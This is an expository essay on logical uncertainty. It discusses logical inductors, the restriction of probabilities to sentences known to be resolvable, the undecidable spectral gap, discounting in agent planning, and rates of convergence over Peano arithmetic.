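A logical inductor over PA can similarly assign probabilities to sentences about stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves for each n that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols, and the probabilities of these sentences also tend to 1. If a theory is inconsistent, "this theory is inconsistent" is a true Σ1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1. But the inductor never becomes completely certain that PA or any stronger consistent theory is consistent.

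### How much the criterion says about independent sentences

Mennen remarks that the logical induction criterion tells us only that the probabilities of independent sentences avoid 0 and 1.

That much follows from another simple strategy. Suppose PA does not refute S but the price of S tends to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total, and the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Some worlds in which S is true are never ruled out, and in those worlds the trader's gains have no limit. So the price cannot tend to 0. If PA does not prove S, the same strategy applied to "not S" shows that the price of S cannot tend to 1.

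The criterion also limits how close to 0 and 1 these probabilities can get. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints S, where the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another. The Occam bounds in *Logical Induction* say that if S is independent, its limiting probability lies between

C × 2^(−k) and 1 − C × 2^(−k)

where C is a positive number that depends on the inductor but not on S. The idea is to let one trader bet on every sentence at once, with a budget of 2^(−k) dollars for each. The total is at most one dollar. If a sentence that PA does not refute had a price far below its budget, the trader could buy a huge number of shares in it. If there were no lower limit C on the ratio of price to budget, the trader's possible gains would be unlimited.

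These bounds are usually tiny. If the shortest program that prints a sentence has 1,000 bits, the sentence's probability must be at least C/2^1000, which is too small a bound to help anyone decide how to bet.

A related result applies to any theory that is consistent with PA and whose axioms a program can list. There is a fixed positive number such that, for every n, the limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true never falls below it. This is stronger than giving each axiom a positive probability, since the probability that the first n are all true could then still shrink to 0 as n grows. If ZFC is consistent, for example, a logical inductor over PA gives a positive probability to all of ZFC's theorems about numbers being true.

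Coherence restricts the probabilities of independent sentences much more, because it relates them to one another. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, so is PA. The limiting probability that ZFC is consistent therefore cannot be higher than the limiting probability that PA is.

Berarducci and colleagues constructed the sentence φ from the twin prime conjecture. PA proves that if PA+ (PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent") is consistent, then φ and the conjecture are equivalent. If an inductor gives "PA+ is consistent" a limiting probability of 0.98, its limiting probabilities for φ and the conjecture can differ by at most 0.02.

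We can also add to the language a new predicate that does not appear in the axioms. "The predicate holds of 0", "it holds of 1" and so on are then independent sentences. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's limiting probabilities for these sentences do at least as well, up to a constant factor, as Ray Solomonoff's universal method of prediction. That method gives a positive probability to every sequence that a program can generate and favours sequences with short programs. This result is stronger than a requirement that the probabilities avoid 0 and 1, which would let the inductor ignore every pattern in the sentences. If someone told us the predicate's values one at a time, we could learn any computable pattern in them by updating the limiting probabilities.

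So Mennen's remark is too weak a summary of what the criterion implies. It is closer to the truth about the probability of one particular independent sentence, because the criterion doesn't determine that value and the constant C differs from one inductor to another.

The criterion also does not favour true independent sentences over false ones. "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" have almost the same length, so their Occam bounds are almost equal. The definition of exploitation considers only worlds that the theorem-prover has not ruled out, and it does not single out the world that matches the ordinary numbers. The paper proves that inductors are well calibrated, meaning roughly that sentences with a probability of 70 percent turn out true about 70 percent of the time, but these results are about sentences that PA eventually proves or refutes. An inductor that gives "PA is consistent"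 a limiting probability of 0.6 satisfies the criterion as well as one that gives it 0.99.

### Updating on proofs in any order

A logical inductor does not start with fixed probabilities and update them by the usual rule each time it learns a theorem. Researchers later asked whether a reasoner that did this could also end up with sensible probabilities.

The difficulty is that the order of the proofs can matter. Learning that A implies B rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false, so A becomes less likely and B more likely. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives a real example. The Banach–Tarski paradox is that we can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns that this follows from the axiom of choice may become less confident in the axiom.

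A teacher could exploit this by choosing which theorems to announce. The teacher can lower a sentence's probability by proving that it implies many other sentences, and raise it by proving that many other sentences imply it. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, if a reasoner has computable probabilities and updates only on the announced theorems, the teacher can push some probabilities up and down as far and as often as they like without saying anything false, so those probabilities never converge.

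Sam Eisenstat found a way to prevent this. The reasoner imagines that the announcements come from a random process. At each step, the process picks a sentence from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a positive chance, and rejects any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones under the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The initial probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears. When a theorem is announced, the reasoner updates both on its being true and on its having come next.

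Suppose the process has a one-in-a-million chance of picking S on any given draw. As long as the announcements have not settled S, S could be the next sentence announced, so its probability is at least one in a million. The chance of picking "not S" sets an upper limit in the same way. These limits hold no matter which theorems are chosen.

The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these are exactly the theorems of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent over PA, and every sentence independent of PA has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the probability of "PA is consistent" stays below 1 by at least the chance of picking its negation in a single draw.

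## Whether uncertainty that cannot be settled matters for action

The limits on computable probabilities would matter less if nobody ever had to act on the probability of an undecidable sentence. Mennen thinks this may well be our situation. The argument has three steps:

1. Physics appears to be computable. Given the laws of nature and the present state of a system, a program could calculate what the system will do.
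2. Suppose we are unsure what will happen because we lack mathematical knowledge, not physical knowledge. Some calculation would then supply what we lack, if only we could carry it out.
3. We know in advance that this calculation ends, so sentences about its result are known to be resolvable. Only uncertainty about sentences of this kind has any practical use.

Mennen presents the conclusion as plausible but unproved, and illustrates it with cryptography. An eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a 128-bit key could try all 2^128 keys, and if the message is long enough, only one key will produce readable text. Trying them all at a trillion keys per second would take about 10 billion billion years. The eavesdropper's uncertainty is therefore logical in Mennen's sense.

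The designer of the cipher has a harder question. Theorists usually ask whether any efficient algorithm breaks a cipher with a probability that does not shrink to 0 as the keys get longer, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. This question is about infinitely many key lengths, and the usual axioms might not settle it. Mennen replies that the designer needs only a bounded version. For example, does any program of up to a million bits find a 256-bit key within 2^100 steps, with a probability above one in a million? There are finitely many such programs and keys, so we could in principle try them all. (Without a limit on the program's size, the answer could be a trivial yes, because a huge program can contain a table of all the secret keys.)

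The bounded question is also closer to what the designer wants to know. An attack that takes n^50 steps for an n-bit key is efficient by the theorists' definition, but it takes 2^400 steps against a 256-bit key. A cipher that resists every efficient algorithm once keys are long enough could still be weak at 256 bits. But nobody can try 2^1,000,000 programs, so in practice the designer has to rely on general theorems and conjectures.

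### What happens by a given time, and what ever happens

The argument starts with an assumption about physics. No known process performs hypercomputation, but this does not show that a computer could simulate everything our best theories allow. A commenter in Aaronson's *Open Thread* (2016) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought the question was still open for both the standard model of particle physics and general relativity. The assumption is safer for engineering and chemistry, where computable approximations already work well.

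The second step is true of some questions about the future and false of others. Suppose a computer runs the Goldbach program and rings a bell if the program halts. If physics is computable, a finite calculation settles whether the bell will ring within a hundred years. But "The bell will ring at some time" is a Σ1 sentence, and being able to calculate each successive state does not settle it.

For a real computer, even this second question is bounded. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has not halted after 2^m steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. The question is unbounded only if the memory can keep growing.

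Whether an unbounded question matters also depends on what the agent values. Suppose an agent must choose, once and for all, between two sources of income. The first pays 0.6 a year forever. The second pays 1 a year while a certain program keeps running, and nothing after it halts.

An agent that cares only about its total income over the next 80 years will get 48 from the first source, so it should prefer the second if the program runs for at least 49 years. Now consider an agent that cares about all future years but discounts by 1 percent a year, so that each payment counts for 99 percent of the same payment a year earlier. The first source is worth

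0.6 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 0.6 × 100 = 60

and if the program runs for n years, the second is worth 100 × (1 − 0.99^n). This passes 60 when n reaches 92. A third agent does not discount and cares about its average income in the long run. The first source gives it an average of 0.6, and the second gives it 1 if the program never halts and 0 if it does.

| What the agent values | The second source is better if the program runs for |
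|---|---|
| Total income over 80 years | at least 49 years |
| Total income, discounted by 1 percent a year | at least 92 years |
| Average income in the long run | ever |

The first two agents need the answer to a bounded question. The third needs a probability for a Π1 sentence. To maximise its expected average, it should take the second source if it thinks the program has more than a 60 percent chance of never halting. It needs this probability only because the choice is permanent. If it could switch later, it could start with the second source and move to the first if the program halted, and its average would be at least 0.6 either way.

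More generally, if each year's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and a payoff counts for γ times the same payoff a year earlier, everything after the first n years is worth at most γ^n/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this falls below 0.01 after 917 years, while the whole future is worth up to 100. The same arithmetic applies to someone who is not impatient but thinks each year has a 1 percent chance of being the last. If that chance fell quickly enough over time, the future would have a positive chance of being endless, and the distant years would no longer become negligible.

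*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if an agent knows a computable description of its environment, and either discounts the future or has a finite lifetime, a program can compute a policy as close to optimal as we like. The optimal policy itself is only limit-computable, because finding it can require recognising ties. Two actions whose values agree to a thousand decimal places might be equally good or might differ at the next place. Uncertainty about which is better hardly matters in practice, since an agent that chooses the worse action loses almost nothing.

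The result does not extend to AIXI, a theoretical agent that does not know its environment and starts by assigning some probability to every environment in a very large class that programs can describe. For some choices of those initial probabilities, no program can compute even a nearly optimal policy for AIXI, with discounting or a finite lifetime. The ideal probabilities depend on which programs would eventually produce the observations so far, and there is no limit on how long a program may run before producing them. So a short horizon removes unbounded questions about the future, but an agent can still face unbounded questions in working out what it should ideally believe. A real agent would have to use a computable substitute for those beliefs.

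Unbounded questions also appear in planning problems that do not mention programs. Suppose a planner knows how likely each action is to change the world from one state to another but cannot see the current state. Madani et al., in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal with a probability above 0.9. If there is such a sequence, we can find it by trying longer and longer ones, but if there isn't, the search may never end. A limit of a million actions would make the question bounded. A later paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, shows that even approximate versions of such problems are undecidable without discounting.

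According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, discounting and time limits usually have no reasonable interpretation for autonomous robots or internet agents, which act very many times with no fixed end, so the long-run average reward is the most relevant measure. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) traces the difficulty of this measure mainly to the lack of a property called contraction. Contraction means that an error about the value of the distant future shrinks at each step as we calculate back to the present, which happens with discounting but not with averages. Because every robot wears out, its owner will actually receive the average over a long but finite working life, and the long-run average is a convenient approximation to that.

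### An undecidable question about matter

Physicists often replace a large finite system with an infinite one. A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Physicists call a system gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount as the system grows, and gapless if the possible energies form a continuous range just above the lowest. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it is gapped or gapless.

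Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a system is gapped or gapless. Their systems are square grids of identical particles in which only neighbours interact, in the same way everywhere, so a few finite tables of numbers describe each system completely. For every number n, they construct a system that is gapped if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n and gapless if it does not.

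The construction makes the lowest-energy state encode an entire run of the machine. Reaching the halting state adds a little energy, but the energy from a single run is too small to matter on a large grid. So the interactions also force the grid into a non-repeating pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the run along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, it halts in every square that is large enough, and the extra energies add up. It also follows that for any consistent axioms that a program can recognise, there is a particular system for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that it has a gap.

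We can calculate the energies of any finite grid to any accuracy, though the calculation may be enormous. But measurements or simulations of finite grids may be a poor guide to the infinite one. As the grid grows, one of these systems can look gapless until a gap suddenly appears at a certain size. No program can compute this size for every system in the family, and it can be larger than any sample anyone could make. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that no method of extrapolating from finite sizes can work for all systems.

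This result fits Mennen's argument better than it might seem to. If the gap appeared only once the grid had 10^100 particles on each side, every real sample would behave as if it were gapless. Predicting an experiment requires knowing how the real sample behaves, which is a bounded question, and the infinite grid is useful only when it resembles that finite sample.

The difficulty also arises in an infinite system with no boundary. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that produces upper bounds converging to the true gap of such a system. It also proves that no algorithm can produce lower bounds that always converge to it. Suppose we know that the gap is either 0 or at least 1. If it is 0, an upper bound will eventually fall below 1 and confirm this. If it is at least 1, we may never find out. The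 problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem and has the same asymmetry as a Σ1 sentence.

Their upper bounds also apply to a model that physicists had studied for other reasons, a magnet whose atoms form a kagome lattice, which is a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Simulations first suggested that it was gapped, but later ones found signs that it was gapless. The algorithm gives an upper bound on the infinite system's gap of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. This bound leaves both possibilities open, but it does not rely on extrapolation.

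The undecidable systems are highly artificial, and at least one family of them is fragile. In 2020 physicists extended the undecidability result to one-dimensional chains, using markers that divide a chain into segments, each with its own run of the machine. Each marker slightly lowers the energy, by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a small fixed energy penalty ε for each marker. Beyond a certain segment length, the penalty is larger than the amount by which the marker lowers the energy, so it no longer matters whether the machine would halt in a longer segment. However small ε is, we can decide whether the infinite chain has a gap by checking chains up to a critical length. The penalty works much like a discount rate, because it makes sufficiently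 late halting irrelevant. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not expect an equally simple change to work for the two-dimensional systems, whose pattern of squares is much more rigid.

### Bets that only one side can collect

The owner of a ticket that pays a dollar if a program halts can collect as soon as it halts. A ticket that pays a dollar if the program never halts is worthless to someone who wants the money, even if they are sure the program never halts, because the payment never falls due. Adding a deadline fixes this, because "the program halts within a trillion steps" is a bounded sentence, and running the program for that many steps will show which side wins.

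But the deadline also changes what the bet is about. A logical inductor's probabilities for the contradiction hunter showed that repeatedly extending the deadline does not always give us back a bet on the original sentence.

We could instead let the second ticket pay when somebody proves that the program never halts. Take the person who gave Goldbach's conjecture a 0.80 chance of being provable in PA, a 0.05 chance of being refutable and a 0.15 chance of being independent. Suppose tickets on the conjecture and on its negation pay only when someone finds the relevant PA proof, people eventually find every such proof, and the prize earns interest until then. The person should pay 80 cents for the ticket on the conjecture and 5 cents for the ticket on its negation. These prices add up to only 85 cents, even though the person is certain that the conjecture is either true or false.

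*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2001) defends prices like these, developing a point from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A bettor cares whether people will discover that a claim is true, since only then does the bet pay. The usual argument that the two prices must add up to a dollar assumes that one of the tickets is sure to pay, which is in doubt here. Weatherson shows that such a bettor can avoid valuing one collection of tickets below another that can never pay more by following the rules of probability adapted to intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not automatically a theorem. Under these rules, a ticket on "A or not A" can also be priced at 85 cents, since it pays only when one of the two separate tickets does.

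This explains the prices but doesn't show that they measure belief in the conjecture. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek describes the objection that a bet on a claim measures the probability that the claim is true and that someone verifies it. If nobody can verify the claim, betting cannot reveal how probable a person thinks it is. Hájek suggests that this makes the betting interpretation of probability incomplete. Someone who defines probability by bets could reply that there is no further opinion to reveal, but the person in the example has one, since they are 95 percent confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

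The agent that chose permanently between two incomes also shows that a probability can guide action even when no one can settle a bet on it. The agent never learns that the program runs forever, but it receives its income every year, and its choice depends on whether its probability is above 60 percent. This example works only because the agent values an endless future. For the agents that discount the future or have a finite lifetime, a bet with a late enough deadline could guide the choice equally well.

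### General facts and particular calculations

Someone who cares only about bounded questions may still need general facts to answer them. A commenter on Mennen's post gave the example that n objects can be ordered in n! ways, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Suppose we want the first digit of the number of orders for 100 objects. A program that counts the orders one by one could not finish in any practical amount of time. The general fact lets us calculate 100! instead, which takes fewer than a hundred multiplications and gives about 9.3 × 10^157, so the digit is 9. The commenter concluded that we need some way to reason about general facts, whether or not it uses probabilities, or people who do reason about them will outplay us.

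Mennen replied that for any particular n, we know in advance that the claim can be resolved, since we could count the orders and check. This is true for 100 objects, but it does not explain how anyone would find the shortcut. People find it by proving the general fact, and that proof is short because it does not treat each n separately.

The general fact about orders is a theorem, so nobody needs a probability for it. A better test case is a shortcut that relies on an unproved claim. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, is true. Someone who was 90 percent sure of that hypothesis had reason to be at least 90 percent sure of the test's verdict on a 2,000-digit number. Mennen could answer that this person needed only the claim that the test is right for all numbers of up to 2,000 digits,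 which is resolvable. But the person's main reason for believing this bounded claim would have been their reason for believing the general hypothesis. Even if they assigned the 90 percent only to the bounded claim, they would have had to think about the general hypothesis to arrive at that figure.

Estimating how likely a conjecture is to be true also helps people decide which proofs to look for. Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture has a 95 percent chance of being true and, if it is true, a 2 percent chance of having a proof short enough to find in a year. The chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 percent. "There is a proof of at most a million symbols" is a bounded sentence, but the mathematician estimates its probability from the probability that the conjecture is true.

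Mennen considered this point in the same exchange. A system that combines many rules of thumb, as a logical inductor does, could include rules that estimate how likely a sentence is to be true, but use only those rules' predictions about short proofs. Mennen granted that someone who wants to design a good rule of thumb may have to think about truth directly, but suggested that their opinion about truth need not be a probability. This suggestion is hard to apply to the mathematician's calculation, where the 95 percent is one of the numbers multiplied. Another kind of score might replace it, but that score would have to combine with other evidence much as a probability does.

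Sometimes the unprovability of a general claim would itself have practical consequences. The most famous case is P ≠ NP, the conjecture, still open in early December 2026, that some problems have no fast method of solution even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly. In 1991 Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi studied what would follow if PA could not prove it. According to Urquhart's (2008) summary in the mailing-list thread *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, their main result is that a proof of independence by the standard methods, which use fast-growing functions, would imply that SAT has an almost efficient algorithm. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of "true" and "false" for its variables, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

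The reasoning resembles the explanation of why PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. P ≠ NP is equivalent to the Π2 sentence that every fast algorithm gives a wrong answer to some SAT problem. If we list the fast algorithms, we can define f(i) as the problem size by which each of the first i algorithms has made a mistake. The standard methods would establish that PA cannot prove P ≠ NP by showing that f grows too fast. In that case, some algorithm near the start of the list makes no mistakes until the problems are enormous. Ben-David and Halevi deduce that a single algorithm would solve SAT on infinitely many huge ranges of problem sizes. Its running time on problems of size n in those ranges would be at most n to a power that grows so slowly with n that it would stay below 5 for any problem anyone could write down.

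In those ranges, a cipher that relied on the difficulty of SAT would be insecure even if P ≠ NP were true. However, the result does not show that the ranges include the sizes people use. Ben-David and Halevi's theorem also covers only methods of proving independence that would still work if we added every true Π1 sentence to PA's axioms. This excludes methods that prove a true Π1 sentence independent, because adding the sentence makes it provable. Chow (2008), replying to Urquhart, points to Friedman's Π1 sentences, which ZFC cannot prove for reasons unrelated to fast-growing functions. If someone proved P ≠ NP independent by showing that it implies the consistency of PA, for example, no almost efficient algorithm would follow, and a cipher's designer would have no new reason to worry.

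## Restricting logical uncertainty to sentences known to be resolvable

If probabilities are useful only for sentences that a calculation is certain to settle, a theory of logical uncertainty could ignore all others. Mennen hopes that a method limited to these sentences could handle them better than a logical inductor, which has to assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. There are four natural ways to choose which sentences to include.

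The widest scope for logical uncertainty contains all arithmetical sentences. The second contains the sentences known to be resolvable if true, and their negations, since doubt about a sentence is also doubt about its negation. These are the Σ1 and Π1 sentences and any others that someone has shown to be equivalent to one, as Lagarias did for the Riemann hypothesis. The third contains the sentences that PA in fact resolves. The fourth, Mennen's, contains the sentences that someone has shown to be resolvable.

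| Sentence | All sentences | Σ1, Π1 or equivalent | Resolvable in PA | Known to be resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tower of one hundred 3s begins with a 7" | in | in | in | in |
| "p halts", for a program p that does halt, though nobody has shown it | in | in | in | out |
| "PA is consistent" | in | in | out | out |
| The twin prime conjecture | in | out so far | nobody knows | out |

The six-state machine Antihydra could belong in the second row. If it halts, PA proves that it does, but nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The third row depends on the proof system. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so with ZFC in place of PA, the last two entries in that row would both be "in".

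### Why the third scope cannot serve as a test

Suppose a program R could determine, for every sentence, whether PA resolves it. We could then find out whether a given program p halts by running R on the sentence "p halts". If R outputs no, p never halts, because PA proves every true sentence of the form "p halts". If R outputs yes, we can search through PA's proofs until we find a proof or a refutation of "p halts", and we can trust the result because PA is sound. This method would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so R cannot exist.

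"PA resolves φ" is a Σ1 sentence, since it means that some number codes a PA proof of φ or of its negation. If it is true, a search will confirm it, but the same search also settles φ, so we no longer need a probability for φ. If it is false, the search never ends, and PA cannot prove that it is false, because PA never proves that a sentence is independent of PA.

We might instead admit a sentence only if PA proves that PA resolves it. This turns out to admit exactly the same sentences:

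1. If PA resolves φ, then "PA resolves φ" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves it by Σ1-completeness.
2. If PA proves "PA resolves φ", then that sentence is true by Σ1-soundness, so PA resolves φ.

The second step fails for theories that are not Σ1-sound. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that it resolves every sentence, including those it neither proves nor refutes.

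Using a stronger theory also doesn't increase the set of sentences that we can show PA resolves. If set theory proves "PA resolves φ" and is Σ1-sound, then PA does resolve φ, and so PA also proves "PA resolves φ". But the proof in set theory may be much shorter. For example, set theory has a short proof of Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence ends. It follows that PA resolves any question such as "Does the sequence from 1,000 take an even number of steps?"

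The fourth scope therefore differs from the third only in what people have shown so far. It gains sentences and never loses them, and it would eventually include every resolvable sentence if the search for proofs went on forever.

A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x, and the estimate was too high in every case anyone had checked. Consider, for example, the sentence "the first whole number at which the estimate is too low is even". Until 1914 nobody knew whether there was any such number, so the sentence was outside the fourth scope. Littlewood then proved that there are infinitely many, so we now know that testing one number after another would settle the sentence, though nobody has settled it. Results cited in plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* place the first such number between 10^19 and about 1.4 × 10^316.

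### Why logical inductors have no computable rate

Mennen's main complaint about logical inductors is that their good properties hold only in the limit, with no computable bound on how soon they take effect. He considers such properties useless in practice. Convergence alone is easy to achieve, but according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the difficulty is recognising patterns well before proofs are available.

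Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Logical Induction* that no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence. A rate here is a function f that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day. If PA proves φ, the price of φ must be above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). Suppose some computable function did this. To find out whether PA proves φ, we could run two searches in parallel:

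- The first looks for a PA proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n, later than day f(φ, 1/b), on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because f rules out such a day. If PA does not prove φ, the first search never succeeds, but the limiting price of φ is below 1. If that limit is 0.9, for example, the price stays below 0.95 from some day on, so the second search eventually succeeds with b = 20.

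We could therefore always find out whether PA proves a sentence. No program can do this, because such a program would let us decide whether any given program halts, so f is not computable.

Restricting f to Σ1 sentences does not avoid the problem, because if φ is "p halts", the two searches determine whether p halts. The argument relies only on the fact that the inductor's limiting price for an unprovable sentence is below 1, so it applies to any estimation method with that property.

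If we already know that PA resolves φ, we don't need the second search. We can find out whether φ is provable by searching PA's proofs, so the argument doesn't rule out a computable rate for such sentences. Mennen wants to use this exception.

In a footnote, Mercier and colleagues consider a similar restriction for probabilities that give every arithmetical truth probability 1. Such probabilities are computable only over the bounded sentences, but Mercier and colleagues call the restriction "draconian" because it gives up the rich language that Putnam wanted. Mennen does not need the sentences his restriction excludes, but he has a different difficulty. A long enough search computes the coherent probability of any resolvable sentence, which is 1 or 0, but we want a good estimate before the search ends.

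### A bound that is too large to use

We can give a market in resolvable sentences a computable rate of convergence by fixing the price of a sentence at 1 or 0 as soon as the theorem-prover settles it. Traders cannot exploit this, because a share is then worth exactly its price in every remaining world. The price of φ is correct from that day on. We can calculate the day by running the theorem-prover until it settles φ, but we then learn the bound no earlier than we learn whether φ is true.

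A more useful bound would depend only on the length of the proof that φ is resolvable. Let B(n) be the smallest number such that, whenever PA proves "PA resolves φ" in at most n symbols, PA proves or refutes φ in at most B(n) symbols. We can compute B(n) by listing all strings of up to n symbols, keeping those that are proofs of this kind, and searching for the shortest proof or refutation of each φ. Every search ends because PA is Σ1-sound, and B(n) is the length of the longest proof or refutation we find.

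But B grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove always yields a value. To see this, let h be such a function, for example the one that takes k to a tower of k 3s. For each k, Gödel's technique gives a sentence φₖ that PA proves equivalent to "PA has no proof of φₖ with at most h(k) symbols".

If PA had a proof of φₖ that short, it could also refute φₖ by verifying that proof, which would make PA inconsistent. So no such proof exists, and φₖ is true. Only finitely many strings have at most h(k) symbols, so PA can prove φₖ by checking them all, but every proof of φₖ has more than h(k) symbols.

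The proof that φₖ is resolvable is much shorter. PA proves once, for all k, that h(k) exists, that checking the strings up to that length terminates, and that PA can verify the outcome. Applying this to a particular k adds only a few symbols per digit of k. For k = 1,000,000, adding a few dozen symbols to the general argument proves that φₖ is resolvable, while the shortest proof of φₖ itself has more symbols than the value of a tower of a million 3s.

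The same argument works if we replace the tower with any other function that PA proves always yields a value, so B outgrows them all. In the early 1950s Georg Kreisel characterised these functions using the ordinals that appear in the proof of Goodstein's theorem. They are the functions computed by programs whose steps we can label with decreasing ordinals, using a simple rule and keeping every label below one fixed ordinal smaller than ε₀. Some of them grow far faster than towers. PA cannot prove that B always yields a value, just as it cannot prove this for the function behind Goodstein's theorem.

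B is a worst-case bound, and most proofs of resolvability give a tighter one. For example, we can settle whether a 2,000-digit number is a semiprime by trying only divisors of up to 1,000 digits. But a guarantee that the estimate will be correct after 10^1000 divisions is no more useful than B. Mennen's proposal will be useful only if someone finds a method whose estimates are provably good long before brute force would finish.

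For lists of theorems, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* already gives a computable bound on how many times a trader can buy theorems for under 90 cents. The algorithm combines many traders into one, limiting trader k's losses to one dollar and giving it a weight of 2^(−k−1). The combined trader can never be more than a dollar ahead, and the other traders can cost it at most two dollars, so trader k can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. If trader k buys theorems for under 90 cents, it gains at least 10 cents each time, so it can do this at most 60 × 2^k times.

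If we number the traders in order of program length, a trader with a 50-bit program has a number of about 2^50, and the limit on its purchases has more than 300 trillion digits. This limit restricts only how many bargains the trader can find, and the last one could come arbitrarily late.

### Opening the market late

Mennen suggests a simple modification to a logical inductor, in which the market in a sentence opens only after the theorem-prover has proved that the sentence is resolvable. PA proves this for exactly the sentences it resolves, so every resolvable sentence eventually gets a market and no other sentence does. The theorem-prover therefore eventually settles every bet.

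The market in "the tower of one hundred 3s begins with a 7" would open once the theorem-prover had shown that the program for the tower halts, long before anyone could know the digit. The market in "PA is consistent" would never open. If a program halts but the only feasible way to prove it is to run the program to the end, the market in "this program halts" would open when the answer was already available, so nobody would have time to trade.

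Mennen admits that this modification alone improves nothing, because it only moves the uncomputable wait to an earlier stage. No program can calculate, for every sentence, a day by which its market will open if it ever does. With such a program, we could decide whether PA resolves a sentence by checking whether its market had opened by that day, but resolvability is undecidable. Once a market has opened, we can compute a bound on when it will close, but that bound may be as large as the one given by B. Mennen hopes that people will find better methods if they stop trying to cover sentences not known to be resolvable.

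Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on the Benford test describes an algorithm whose guarantee covers only sentences that ZFC proves or refutes. To estimate a sentence's probability, the algorithm searches for a simple class containing it, such as sentences of the form "this number, written in up-arrow notation, begins with a 1". It then uses the proportion of true sentences among the earlier members of the class. It also checks that no simple program can pick out a subclass with a clearly different proportion. If the class is random relative to every such program, the algorithm's estimates converge to the right proportion.

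The algorithm goes through the members of a class in order and stops counting at the first one it cannot settle in the time allowed. If the fifth member were independent of ZFC, the count would never get past four, however much time the algorithm had, so leaving out unresolvable sentences does help here. A different algorithm might be able to skip the unsettled members, but easily settled sentences may not be typical of the rest. The theorem still gives only a limit, with no rate of convergence.

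### What the restriction leaves out

The restriction excludes programs that might halt but that nobody has shown to halt. People working on the six-state busy beaver need some idea of how likely a machine is to halt so they can decide whether to look for a proof that it runs forever or simulate it for longer. Mennen's restriction allows the sentence "Antihydra halts within 10^100 steps", but the probability of that sentence is a poor guide to whether Antihydra can be proved to run forever, since the machine could halt later.

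The restriction also excludes most open conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture. The lowest proven bound fell three times in 2026, to 240 in work by Julia Stadlmann, to 212 at the company Axiom Math and then to 186, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Under Mennen's restriction, the twin prime conjecture is not assigned a probability, so these results cannot make it more probable.

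Mathematicians used the Riemann hypothesis for generations before anyone proved it. A social media post quoted in NDTV Profit's *What Is Reimann Hypothesis That Anthropic Mathematician Claims To Have Solved?* refers to thousands of papers that begin by assuming it. Nobody had shown in advance that the hypothesis was resolvable, so it entered Mennen's scope only once it was proved. A market that waited for a proof of resolvability would have had no price for it while mathematicians wanted one.

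Some conjectures are known to be resolvable before anyone proves or refutes them. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, but his proof did not show how large. One of his students later showed that 3^(3^15), a number with almost seven million digits, was large enough. Only finitely many cases then remained, so the claim that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes was known to be resolvable. Harald Helfgott proved it decades later, in 2013.

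### The case for including Σ1 sentences

There are good reasons to restrict logical uncertainty to Σ1 and Π1 sentences instead. We can recognize these forms by reading a sentence, without first proving that it is resolvable. A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when PA proves it, so doubt about it is doubt about what PA's axioms imply. That is logical uncertainty by the definition on LessWrong's wiki, even if nobody knows that a search for the answer will end.

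Stopping at Σ1 and Π1 sentences is also principled, because a computable rule can converge on the truth of every such sentence, but no computable rule can do so for every Π2 sentence.

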